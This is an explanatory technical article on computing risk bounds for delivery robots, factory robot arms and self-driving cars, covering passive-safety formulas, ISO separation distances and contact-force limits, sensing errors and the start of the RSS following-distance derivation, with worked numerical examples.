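# Bounding the risk that robots and self-driving vehicles pose to people in changing surroundings

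## What a bound on risk to people says

Delivery robots share pavements with pedestrians, factory robots reach into areas where staff are working, and self-driving cars share the road with everyone else on it. A risk bound is a limit on the harm such machines may do to people, together with the conditions under which that limit holds. Engineers can compute one, but they cannot promise that nobody will ever be harmed. Part of the computation is ordinary mechanics, such as how far a machine travels while braking. The rest depends on people's behaviour and the surroundings, both of which can change after the bound is computed.

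Suppose a delivery robot is driving along a pavement at 5 miles per hour, about 2.2 metres per second, past a shop doorway that it cannot see into, and somebody may step out. Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics, which run delivery robots in Chicago, told CBS News that their robots cannot go faster than this and that they slow down near pedestrians.

### Hazard, exposure, severity and risk

The basic vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards. A hazard is a potential source of harm, which at the doorway is the robot's moving mass. Exposure is how often people are where the hazard can reach them, which is a few times a day at a stockroom door and hundreds of times in ten minutes at a school gate. Severity is how bad the harm is, and a knock that bruises one adult may put a frail one in hospital. *Arizona Woman Sues Food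 Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) reports a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that a delivery robot repeatedly struck and injured her.

Risk combines the severity of harm with its probability, which depends on how often someone is exposed, how often a dangerous event then happens, and how often no one manages to avoid the harm. In an invented example, a person steps out in front of a robot on one pass in 50, the robot is then too close to stop one time in 20, and the person dodges it nine times out of ten. Contact therefore happens about once in 10,000 passes. Sending the robot down the other side of the street makes it less likely that someone steps out in front of it. Slowing the robot down makes it more likely to stop in time, probably makes it easier to dodge, and makes any contact milder.

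An ISO/IEC guide advises writers to avoid the word "safe" where they can, because readers take it to mean free of all risk, and some risk always remains. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on society's current values.

### The form of a risk bound

Every risk bound has the same form: if these assumptions hold, harm stays below this limit. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, wrote such statements as logical formulas and proved them with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. One of their results concerns what roboticists call passive safety: the robot never touches anyone while it is moving. The proof lets the robot carry on, instead of braking, only while the gap to the nearest person or object is larger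 than

v²/(2b) + Vv/b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + ε(v + V))

Here v is the robot's speed, b its braking deceleration and A its greatest acceleration. V is the highest speed at which a person might move. The last symbol, ε, is the longest time that can pass between two control decisions, including delays in the sensors and the computer. For a robot that holds its speed, A is zero and the formula shrinks to

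(v²/(2b) + εv) + V(v/b + ε)

The first bracket is the distance the robot covers before it stops. The other term is the distance a person could cover towards it in that time.

Suppose the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, decides five times a second (so ε is 0.2 seconds) and allows for people who walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. It needs 1.3 seconds and 1.65 metres to stop. In that time a person can come 1.95 metres closer, so the gap must be at least 3.6 metres. Since the robot cannot see into the doorway, it must act as if someone were already there. If the pavement is wide enough for the robot to pass the door at a distance of 1.5 metres, the formula allows a speed of just under 1 metre per second, less than half the robot's maximum.

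Each of these numbers rests on assumptions, which fall into five groups:

- Physics: brakes and paving together give at least 2 metres per second squared. If wet leaves halve that, the gap grows from 3.6 to about 6.5 metres.
- Sensing: the robot recognises the doorway as a place where a person may appear, detects anyone who does appear within one control cycle, and measures the distance correctly. Any error in the measured distance has to go on top of the gap.
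- People's behaviour: nobody comes out faster than 1.5 metres per second. For a child who runs out at 4 metres per second the gap would have to be almost 7 metres.
- The machine's own response: the control program really does run every 0.2 seconds, and the brakes act when it commands them. Mitsch and colleagues point out that without such a time limit the robot would not be safe at all, since its control program might never run.
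- Operating conditions: a level, paved street with ordinary shops, in daylight and dry weather. The vehicle industry calls such a description the operational design domain, or ODD.

Unlike the rest, the operating conditions, such as "ordinary shops", have no term in the formula. Engineers chose the values of b and V for a street with ordinary shops, and the same values may be wrong on another street.

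A proof cannot show that its assumptions are true. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification covers every possible run of the model, including infinitely many that no test could reach, but cannot show that the model is realistic. Tests on a real robot involve real physics, but their results cover only the situations that somebody tried.

### Why some assumption about people is unavoidable

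The assumption about people looks like the weakest of the five, but without it the robot could never set off. In the formula, the required gap grows without limit as V grows, so no gap would be large enough if a person could move at any speed.

Cars face the same difficulty. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any future time. Their example is a car in the middle of a motorway, surrounded by other cars. Any of those cars could swerve into it, and no action it takes can rule that out. They write that a car could avoid such positions only by staying parked.

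Fraichard (2014), in *Will the Driver Seat Ever Be Empty?*, started instead from the time a machine has to react. An inevitable collision state is one from which a collision follows whatever the machine does next. If the robot is moving at full speed towards a person standing still 1 metre ahead, and the pavement leaves no room to swerve, it is in such a state, because braking alone takes 1.2 metres. To stay out of these states, a machine must look ahead for at least as long as it needs to decide and then escape, and it must know what everything around it will do in that time. Fraichard's own example is a robot in a trash compactor, between a fixed plate and a moving one. A guarantee is possible there because the moving plate approaches at a known, constant speed. People's movements are not known in advance, and the guarantee no longer holds if what happens differs at all from what was predicted.

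### Worst-case and probabilistic bounds

There are two ways to fill that gap in knowledge. A worst-case bound covers every behaviour inside an assumed set and uses no probabilities. The 3.6-metre rule is one such bound. It holds for anyone who moves at up to 1.5 metres per second in any direction, even if they change their mind along the way. But the set of places a person could reach keeps growing. Our pedestrian could be anywhere within 1.5 metres of the door after one second, and within 15 metres after ten. Fraichard (2015), in *Motion Safety with People*, observes that the possible positions eventually fill the whole environment, so a planner required to avoid all of them forever finds no path. Passive safety is a weaker requirement that avoids this problem, because the robot has to look ahead only until it has stopped, which takes 1.3 seconds.

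A worst-case bound covers only the cases in its set. If the set leaves out a child running out of a door, the bound gives no guarantee for that child and no estimate of how often children run out of that door.

A probabilistic bound starts from records of what people have done. Suppose engineers have watched thousands of people leave shops and can show that 99% of them come out at less than 1.5 metres per second. The same 3.6-metre gap is then enough for at least 99% of exits. If a fleet of robots meets 500 exits a day, the bound does not cover about five of them. Few of those five will end in contact, since most people see the robot. But the bound puts no limit on how fast those five people move, and it holds only while future exits resemble the recorded ones.

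Fraichard holds that probabilities cannot give a strict guarantee and that a designer who uses them can only minimise risk. This is right for a single encounter but seems too strong in general, because a statement about frequencies can be proved, given an assumption about where the data come from. Conformal prediction, for example, uses past prediction errors to construct a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. A harder limit is the amount of data needed to bound the risk of rare harms. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a fleet would need to drive about 30 billion miles to support a claim of one fatality per billion hours from driving data alone, and would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

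### Collision, injury and blame

A bound can limit contact, injury or fault. The 3.6-metre rule only partly bounds collisions, because a person can still walk into the robot once it has stopped. Fraichard defends such limited guarantees with the motto "Better guarantee less than guarantee nothing", and adds that there would be no collisions if everything that moves kept to passive safety. That is a reasonable defence, but a person can still fall over a robot that has stopped in front of a door. According to Government Technology, a Chicago man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches; a company representative described the incident differently.

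Mitsch and colleagues also prove a stricter property, passive friendly safety, which requires the stopped robot to leave the other party enough room to stop as well. That distance is V²/(2b') + τV, where b' is the other party's braking and τ their reaction time. For a walker who reacts in half a second and slows at 1.5 metres per second squared, it is 1.5 metres, which increases the gap at the doorway from 3.6 to 5.1 metres. This property also assumes that people notice the robot and can stop.

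A bound on injury allows contact but limits how hard it may be. It suits robots that work within arm's reach of staff, where a ban on contact would stop the work. It requires assumptions about how much force a human body can withstand.

Bounds on blame come mainly from work on self-driving cars. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of distance formulas proposed by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident and can compensate for reasonable mistakes by others, but it does not guarantee that the car stays out of accidents. If "reasonable" means that people come through the doorway at walking pace, the robot can hit the running child without violating the bound. A designer may consider that legally acceptable, but the child's parents are unlikely to accept it.

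These bounds, as engineers usually write them, do not cover some kinds of harm. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn reportedly entered a junction against a red light, and a bus driver braked so sharply that standing passengers fell. Rhein-Zeitung's *Mehrere Verletzte* (2026) reported up to nine people injured. A limit on contact between robots and pedestrians would not have covered any of these injuries.

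### Three sources of danger

A bound can fail because a component breaks, for example when a brake cable snaps or a sensor stops sending data. Preventing harm from such faults is called functional safety, and the car industry's standard for it is ISO 26262. But a car whose parts pass every test can, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put it, "still crash into everyone and everything" because its decisions are bad.

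A design that does not suit the situation is a separate danger, even when every part works. Zhao, Yurtsever and colleagues (2022) explain in *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* that a second standard, ISO 21448, exists to address this danger. It aims to reduce unsafe scenarios, including those nobody has thought of yet as well as those designers know about.

The surroundings can also change after somebody has checked the design. If the shop closes and a nursery school opens in its place, the assumption of 1.5 metres per second becomes false, even though the robot works as well as before and its sensors detect the same door.

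Real accidents have mixed causes. In March 2026 a Serve robot drove through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. The company's chief executive said that all three of its sensors failed at once, which suggests broken parts. However, AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) describes three sensor systems that all failed to detect the glass, which suggests a design that does not reliably detect clean glass. A change of season may also have contributed. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) quotes the roboticist Vijay Kumar, who says that winter dirt makes shelter glass easier to detect and that rain can make it transparent again. He suspects a change in light and reflections but does not claim to know.

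The Tallinn crash is just as hard to classify. According to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*, the chief operating officer of Starship Technologies, which developed the robot, said that a light sensor had not worked properly. He also mentioned darkness, a lit billboard behind the traffic lights, and car and pedestrian signals that lined up from the robot's position. Starship's robots had crossed that junction more than 4,000 times without trouble. Even if every crossing carried a one in 4,000 chance of a crash, there would be more than a one in three chance of completing 4,000 crossings without one.

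### Planner, checker, monitor and fallback

Engineers usually divide the work of enforcing a bound on a moving machine among several parts. A planner proposes the next movement. A checker compares the proposal with the bound and rejects it if the gap would be too small. If no proposal passes, the machine uses a fallback, most often braking. A monitor tests whether the assumptions still hold, for instance whether the wheels are slipping more than the assumed friction allows. The names vary, but *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (Iberraken and Adouane, 2023) includes among the tasks for a self-driving car assessing the risk, choosing a manoeuvre, verifying it and planning an evasive one if necessary.

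The robot in Mitsch and colleagues' proof has a planner, a checker and a fallback. The planner may choose any curve that the robot can steer, and the checker applies the gap formula. Braking needs no check, so if no new curve passes, the robot brakes along the last one that did. The proof goes step by step, starting with the robot at rest. In each cycle, the robot accepts a new movement only if it could still stop in time after the longest possible delay. It can therefore always stop in time, whatever the planner chooses. A monitor has to check the proof's assumptions, such as the values of b and V.

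The speeds, distances and positions that the checker accepts make up the safety envelope, and permissiveness is how much freedom the envelope leaves the machine. After the crash in Chicago, Serve shrank the envelope near bus shelters, where its robots now slow down. At the doorway, a designer who allows only for people walking lets the robot pass at about 1 metre per second. If the designer also allows for the running child, the same formula gives 0.3 metres per second, and the robot takes ten seconds instead of three to pass each door on the street.

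## Setting separation distances and contact limits for robots near workers

Factories have traditionally fenced off robots and stopped them whenever somebody opened the gate. The fence means nobody has to predict what a worker will do, but it rules out jobs that people and robots could share, such as tightening screws on the same engine block. Removing the fence requires a bound like the one for the delivery robot at the shop doorway. That bound is easier to compute in a factory, because the employer decides who comes in and the engineers know the robot's program in advance.

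There are two main ways to protect a worker without a fence. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the distance between the robot and the worker, and the robot stops before the two can touch. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch the worker, but it moves slowly enough for the contact to be harmless.

### Where the rules stand

ISO's 2016 technical specification *Robots and robotic devices*, usually called ISO/TS 15066, described how to set both separation distances and contact limits. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), or ISO 10218-2, which covers the installation of industrial robots. Revising ISO 10218 took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025).

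The new text drops the term "collaborative robot". Whether a robot arm is safe for people depends on its tool, workpiece and program, so only the complete application can be judged safe or unsafe. The introduction to ISO 10218-2 compares a hot metal bolt, a small load that can hurt someone, with a box of paper tissues, a larger load that cannot.

The standard puts the separation distance calculation in a normative annex, which installers must follow if they claim to meet it. The contact limits are in an informative annex, which gives guidance.

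ISO 10218-2 applies to workplaces where the public is excluded or has restricted access and the people near the robot are working adults. Part 1 of ISO's *Robotics* (2025), which covers the robot itself, excludes service robots in places open to the public. Neither part therefore covers a delivery robot on a pavement, although the same mechanics apply to it.

### The protective separation distance

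The protective separation distance is the smallest gap at which a robot can still stop before an approaching person reaches it. ISO/TS 15066 adds up six terms:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

A robot arm swinging towards an approaching worker does not start to slow down until the reaction time, T_r, has passed. During this time, the sensor detects the worker, the computer calculates the gap between worker and robot, and the stop command travels to the brakes. The robot then brakes to a standstill over the stopping time, T_s.

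The worker keeps walking while the robot reacts and brakes, and so approaches by S_h = v_h(T_r + T_s), where v_h is the worker's speed. The robot continues at its own speed, v_r, during the reaction and covers S_r = v_rT_r. If it then slows evenly, its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so its stopping distance, S_s, is v_rT_s/2, which equals v_r²/(2b) for a braking deceleration b. Pupa, Arrfou and colleagues (2021), in *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration*, write these three terms as integrals of speed over time, which also covers uneven braking and a worker who speeds up.

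If the robot brakes at a constant rate and the person walks at a constant speed, the three terms add up to the gap that Mitsch and colleagues proved sufficient for a ground robot moving at constant speed. The remaining three terms account for imperfect sensing.

C, the intrusion distance, is how far a body part can get past the edge of the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. For example, a hand can reach partway between two of the parallel beams in a light curtain. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) takes its formula for C from an earlier edition of the standard ISO 13855: C = 8(d − 14), in millimetres, where d is the sensor's detection capability. A curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide lets a hand reach 128 millimetres through.

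Z_d is the uncertainty in the worker's measured position and Z_r the uncertainty in the robot's. Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, used 0.1 millimetres for Z_r with a KUKA robot arm. That figure is the arm's repeatability, which is how closely it returns to the same point, not how close that point is to its computed position. Bricher and Müller, who also used a KUKA arm, compared the computed position of its tip with the manufacturer's model and found average errors of 7 to 11 millimetres along each axis. An error of a centimetre hardly matters when the gap between worker and robot is over a metre, but errors in the worker's position can be far larger.

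### How fast people are assumed to move

Bricher and Müller explain that when no sensor measures the worker's speed, ISO/TS 15066 uses an assumed speed of 1.6 metres per second at distances above half a metre and 2.0 metres per second at shorter distances. The lower figure is a walking speed, and the higher one allows for the worker reaching out, because a hand can move faster than a person walks.

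Both figures agree with the current edition of ISO 13855, *Safety of machinery* (2024), which covers where to place light curtains and other safeguards. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, from the safety-equipment maker Pilz, gives the standard's formula as S = (K × T) + D_DS + Z. K is the speed of approach, T is the overall response time, D_DS is an allowance for reaching past the safeguard, and Z is a supplement. The formula has no term for the machine's own travel towards the person because it is meant for a fixed danger zone.

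The approach speed, K, is 2.0 metres per second for arms and 1.6 for walking. If the distance calculated with 2.0 is more than 500 millimetres, the engineer may recalculate it with 1.6, but must then use at least 500 millimetres. For a machine that stops in 0.28 seconds, ignoring the allowances, the arm speed gives 560 millimetres and the walking speed gives 448. Because 448 is below the minimum, the safeguard has to stand 500 millimetres away.

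Somebody running for a ringing phone exceeds both speeds and so falls outside the bound, like the running child at the doorway.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot arm reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The worker approaches at 1.6 metres per second, and the engineers allow 0.2 metres in total for intrusion and position errors. The table gives each contribution to the separation distance in metres.

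| Robot speed | Person's approach | Robot's travel during reaction | Stopping distance | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 1.08 |
| 1 m/s | 1.12 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.77 |
| 2 m/s | 1.92 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.52 |

The distance the person walks toward the robot is the largest term at every robot speed, making up two thirds of the gap at 0.5 metres per second and more than half at 2. A faster robot takes longer to stop, so a person walking at the same pace covers more ground before it does. The robot's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, from 6 centimetres to a metre over the same range.

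Stronger braking shortens both the robot's stopping distance and the distance a person covers while it stops. For a robot moving at 1 metre per second, doubling the deceleration reduces the required separation from 1.77 to about 1.25 metres, mostly because the person has less time to approach. Halving the reaction time instead reduces it only to 1.51 metres.

An engineer can also start from the gap and solve for the speed. This robot may move at 0.43 metres per second when the worker is 1 metre away, and at 0.22 metres per second when the worker is 0.75 metres away. At 0.52 metres the permitted speed is zero, because the allowance and the distance the worker covers during the reaction time add up to the whole gap. Under this method alone, the robot therefore cannot work within arm's reach of anyone.

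Pupa and colleagues compute the permitted speed continuously while the arm moves. They limit only the part of its velocity that points towards the worker, since an arm moving away does not reduce the distance between them. They also replace the fixed worker speed of 1.6 metres per second with the measured speed, which seems riskier. If the worker is standing still, the required separation for a robot moving at 1 metre per second shrinks from 1.77 to 0.65 metres, but a worker who sets off at that moment could cover 1.12 metres before the robot stops. Pupa and colleagues assume that people change speed slowly compared with a robot, which is reasonable for an arm that stops in a tenth of a second but not for one that needs 0.7 seconds.

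The braking in the example is realistic. Svarny and colleagues measured a reaction time of 0.1 seconds on their robot arm and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds from 1 metre per second, an average deceleration of 2.3 metres per second squared. Their separation distance was 1.17 metres, including 0.85 metres for the person's approach.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (Escaida Navarro, Mühlbacher-Karrer and colleagues, 2021) calculates a much smaller gap for another robot arm, the UR10e: 0.236 metres, before any allowance for intrusion or for error in the person's position. It uses a top speed of 5 metres per second, a stopping time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping distance of 50 millimetres. These inputs are inconsistent, because an arm that slows evenly from 5 metres per second to rest in 0.1 seconds travels 250 millimetres. Using that distance raises the gap to 0.44 metres. Because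 this is less than half a metre, the person's speed should be taken as 2.0 metres per second, which raises the gap to 0.48 metres, about twice the published figure. The formula gives a valid bound only if the speed, stopping time and stopping distance all describe the same movement.

### Limits on contact

When a robot works within arm's reach of a person, the engineer has to limit the force of any contact. The acceptable force depends on whether the body part can move away. IBF Solutions, a machine-safety firm, distinguishes two kinds of contact. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps a body part that cannot escape, such as a hand caught between a gripper and a table. In transient contact, the robot only pushes the body part aside. For example, an upper arm hit in open space swings back and takes less of the force.

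The contact limits come from experiments in which researchers pressed a probe against adult volunteers and recorded the pressure at which it began to hurt. Pain begins well before bones break, so contact within the limits should leave a healthy adult uninjured.

Force and pressure have separate limits because the same force hurts more when it acts on a smaller area. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) lists the force limits for twelve body regions, from 65 newtons on the face to 220 on the thighs and knees. It also lists each region's stiffness and effective mass, which is the mass the robot has to push aside when it hits that region.

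A robot's program controls speed, so the engineer has to turn a force limit into a speed limit. The method treats the body part as a mass with a spring on its surface. When the robot hits it at relative speed v, the energy available to compress the spring is ½μv². Here μ is the reduced mass, which combines the effective masses of the person and the robot:

μ = 1/(1/m_H + 1/m_R)

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F has absorbed an energy of F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

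v = F/√(μk)

ISO/TS 15066 estimates the robot's effective mass, m_R, as half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its load. The moving parts of the arm that Svarny and colleagues used weigh 23.9 kilograms, so without a load m_R is about 12 kilograms. The table below applies the formula to that arm, using the body data from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi. The last column is for a body part held in place by a wall or a table. Such a part behaves as if it were infinitely heavy, so μ equals m_R.

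| Body region | Force limit (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Effective mass (kg) | Speed if free to move (m/s) | Speed if held fast (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| Lower arm | 160 | 40 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 40 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 10 | 40 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Lower leg | 130 | 60 | 75 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

A robot may hit a free hand more than twice as fast as it may hit the chest, even though both have the same force limit and the hand is three times as stiff. The hand is so light that the robot knocks it aside. A hand against a table can't move away, so the robot's permitted speed falls by more than three quarters. The chest has 40 kilograms behind it and hardly gives way, whether or not it is against a surface.

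The table gives the force limits for clamping. For a brief blow, ISO/TS 15066 allows about twice as much force on most regions other than the head, which would double the allowed speeds for a body part that is free to move. Svarny and colleagues calculated the chest speed from the pressure limit for a brief blow. They assumed a contact area of at least 1 square centimetre, obtained 0.50 metres per second and ran the arm at 0.42 metres per second.

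Bricher and Müller measured safe speeds instead of calculating them. They drove their arm into a force gauge at five speeds, ten times each, horizontally and downwards, where it could squeeze a body part against a surface. Using the limits for clamping, they allowed 0.1 metres per second for the hand and the chest and 0.05 for the lower leg. These speeds are well below those in the last column of the table, and their chest speed is a fifth of the one Svarny and colleagues calculated. Part of the difference comes from the stricter limits, and part from the spring formula, which counts only the energy of the moving arm, whereas a real arm keeps pushing until its controller detects the resistance. The tool also affects the force, and Bricher and Müller present their speeds as valid only for their own screwing task. Where clamping is possible, the calculated speed is at best a first estimate,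 and the installer has to measure the force.

A lighter arm can work faster, because the permitted speed rises as the robot's effective mass falls. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi propose getting the same benefit with control software that makes the arm yield to a push as a lighter arm would. In their simulations, the arm moved faster and stayed within the limits. Unlike a physically lighter arm, though, this one loses its low effective mass if the software fails, so the worker's safety depends on the software working at the moment of impact.

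### What the contact limits leave out

Sharp tools are the most obvious gap. If the arm in the calculation by Svarny and colleagues carried a screwdriver with a tip of 1 square millimetre instead of 1 square centimetre, the same pressure limit would allow 2.4 newtons instead of 240, and the permitted speed would drop from 50 centimetres per second to half a centimetre per second. Even that figure would mislead, because tests of when volunteers feel pain under a blunt probe reveal little about when a point pierces skin. The installer has to cover the tip or keep people away from it. The calculation also leaves out heat, so it gives the same result for a hot bolt as for a cold one.

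The limits are for adults at work. Children are smaller and lighter, and a child's head may be at the height where the designer expected an adult's chest. The rules for the head are much stricter. Svarny and colleagues read ISO/TS 15066 as forbidding any contact between a moving robot and the head, though Bricher and Müller set a speed for the skull of 0.05 metres per second. An installer who follows Svarny and colleagues must keep the moving robot far enough away that it cannot touch anyone's head.

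### Combining the two methods

Svarny and colleagues let the robot run at full speed while the worker is far away, slow to a harmless speed as the worker approaches, and stop only when it has to. Their arm needed a gap of 0.73 metres to slow from 1 metre per second to 0.42, calculated in the same way as for a full stop, and another 0.60 metres to stop from 0.42 metres per second. It therefore began to slow when the worker was 1.33 metres away.

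In the version that finished its task fastest, the arm stopped only if the worker's head came within 0.60 metres. A hand or an elbow could come closer, and the arm carried on at 0.42 metres per second. To apply different rules to heads and hands, the system must tell them apart, so the researchers used a depth camera, which records the distance to each point in the picture, and software that finds the body's joints and facial features. Because the system locates single points such as the nose, they added 11 centimetres to the gap between the nose and the end of the arm to account for the rest of the head and the arm.

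The combined method depends on all the assumptions of both its parts. If the camera mistakes a head for a shoulder, the arm will not stop. If the arm comes down on a hand resting on the table, 0.42 metres per second is nearly three times the calculated speed for a trapped hand and four times the speed that Bricher and Müller allowed.

### When the base moves or the load changes

Many factories now mount robot arms on wheeled platforms, whose speed adds to the arm's. If the platform and the arm each move at 1 metre per second in the same direction and each brake at 2 metres per second squared, the required gap grows from 1.77 to 2.22 metres, with the other numbers from the worked example unchanged. The safeguard also travels with the machine, so engineers cannot mark out a fixed zone on the floor. Since 2024, ISO 13855 has included a calculation for this case, in which the distance changes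 as the machine moves and applies whatever direction people approach from. Akshay Chalana notes in a reader's comment on the article in The Robot Report that ISO 10218 covers arms fixed to mobile platforms but not the dangers of the platform's own travel. A machine on legs may also fall over when its power is cut.

A platform also adds mass to the collision. For a 100-kilogram platform hitting a worker's chest, the speed limit set by the clamping force falls from 0.29 to 0.17 metres per second. If the worker can move away, a heavier platform lowers the limit only slightly more, and never below 0.14, because the reduced mass can't exceed the chest's effective mass of 40 kilograms. A wall behind the worker removes that minimum. The limit for the same platform is then 0.09 metres per second, and heavier platforms must move more slowly.

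The load in the gripper affects both the speed limits and the separation distance. With a 7-kilogram part, the speed limit for the chest falls from 0.29 to 0.25 metres per second. The limit for a free hand barely changes, but the limit for a trapped hand drops from 0.15 to 0.12. A heavy part may also weaken the braking. If braking falls from 2 to 1.5 metres per second squared, the separation distance at 1 metre per second rises from 1.77 to 2.12 metres. An installer who measures everything with an empty gripper will therefore set some speed limits too high and may set the separation distance too short.

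### When a camera replaces a laser scanner

A typical industrial laser scanner sweeps a flat beam across the floor and detects whether something has entered a zone. It cannot distinguish a person from a trolley, so the robot slows down for both. This wastes time, but it also means the scanner can protect people without having to recognise them. A camera system that detects people can ignore the trolley and track each hand separately, but if it fails to recognise somebody, the robot behaves as if that person were not there.

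Camera systems are also slow. Bricher and Müller tested four methods of finding people in images from a depth camera, measuring the time from a signal in front of the camera until the robot had slowed down. The methods' longest delays ranged from 305 milliseconds, for one that locates joints, to 812 milliseconds, for one that labels every visible part of the body. A worker moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.49 to 1.30 metres in that time.

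Even these distances look too small. Bricher and Müller add only 5 millimetres for the robot's own travel, the distance it moves in the 3 milliseconds needed to read its joint angles. But the robot also keeps moving while the camera system locates the worker. If it heads straight for the worker at its top speed of 1.6 metres per second, it could travel up to 1.3 metres more in 812 milliseconds, or a little less if it begins to slow before the end of that time. Bricher and Müller call their system a feasibility study and say it is not ready for factory use.

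The position error, Z_d, grows with distance from the camera. Within 4 metres, the methods that track body parts were accurate to about 15 centimetres in depth, but beyond 5 metres, errors could exceed half a metre. If a camera watches a large hall from one corner, the allowance for position error may therefore need to be larger than the entire separation distance at low speed in the worked example.

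The formula starts from the moment the sensor detects the worker, so it does not account for missed detections. Bricher and Müller found that one of their methods did not detect people in certain poses, and that locating joints became unreliable when something hid part of the body. Svarny and colleagues discarded every detection with a confidence below 0.6 because many of these were false alarms. This prevents needless stops, but it may also discard detections of a real worker who is poorly visible to the camera.

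One alternative is a laser scanner that measures in three dimensions. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* (Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses one to monitor an industrial arm that can lift 25 kilograms. The software subtracts the robot from the scan and treats any other moving person, animal or object as an intruder. It also loads a copy of the robot's program and computes where the arm will be next, so only the intruder's movements have to be predicted. The researchers checked the system by watching video recordings and found it safe within limited ranges of robot and human speeds.

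Whatever the sensor, the whole system from detection to braking must be reliable enough to protect a person's life. ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of control systems, grades them by performance level. Level d, for example, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. The previous robot standard often required level d for all safety functions, according to the sensor maker SICK in *More safety for humans and machines*, whereas the new one sets a level for each function based on its risk. The previous standard also required a category 3 architecture, in which no single fault can disable the protection. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* explains that this is no longer mandatory if the probability of a dangerous failure is low enough.

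Camera systems fall far short of such figures. If a camera takes ten pictures a second and the software finds the worker in 99.9% of them, it misses the worker 36 times an hour. A single miss delays the reaction by a tenth of a second, which at a robot speed of 1 metre per second uses up 26 centimetres of the gap, and a designer can allow for that. Three misses in a row use up 78 centimetres. If misses were independent, this would happen about once in 28,000 hours, which is about 36 times as often as level d permits for dangerous failures. The comparison is loose, because performance levels mainly concern faults in the equipment, and a camera without faults can still miss a worker. The calculation also understates how often three misses in a row would occur, because misses are not independent. A worker who bends down behind the engine block is likely to stay hidden for many pictures in a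 row.

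## Setting vehicle following distances when roads and brakes vary

An installer can measure how quickly a robot arm stops and expect much the same result the next day. A car's braking varies with the road, and the gap it needs also depends on the brakes of the car in front, which are unknown. Unlike a worker who may walk towards a robot, the car in front is moving away, so the car behind can count on some of the distance the front car will travel before it stops. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, gives a formula for how much of that distance to count on.

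### Reasonable care as a set of rules

Like a self-driving car boxed in on a motorway, human drivers cannot guard against everything that others might do, and the law does not require them to. The duty of care in tort law, which governs compensation for harm, requires drivers to take reasonable care, so they can make some assumptions about what others will do. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) expresses those assumptions as numbers. It starts from five rules: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on right of way, be careful where you cannot see far, and avoid any avoidable accident if you can do so without causing another.

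Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted rules that were useful as well as careful. They rejected a reading of the duty of care that would let a car change lanes only when nobody behind would have to adjust their speed, because such a car would block traffic in most countries.

The rule about hitting someone from behind uses three defined terms. A gap is a safe distance if the car behind can stop without a collision even when the car in front brakes as hard as the assumptions allow. If the gap is shorter, the situation is dangerous, even if a crash is not imminent. The car behind must then make the proper response. During its response time, its acceleration may be anything up to an assumed maximum. After that, it must brake at no less than a set rate until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Once stopped, it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous.

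The proof that this rule prevents rear-end collisions goes step by step, like the one for the delivery robot. When a safe gap is about to become too short, it equals the safe distance, which is just long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The response ends with a safe gap or a stationary car, and the same argument applies again from there. The car can apply the rule to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest resulting limit, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

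### Deriving the following distance

Let v_r be the speed of the rear car, v_f the speed of the front car and ρ the response time. In the worst case, the front car brakes just as the rear car is speeding up.

1. During the response time the rear car accelerates at a. It covers v_rρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b_r, the least braking that the engineers count on, and covers another (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r).
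3. Meanwhile the front car brakes at b_f, the hardest braking that they allow for, and covers v_f²/(2b_f).

The gap has to make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

d = v_rρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b_r) − v_f²/(2b_f)

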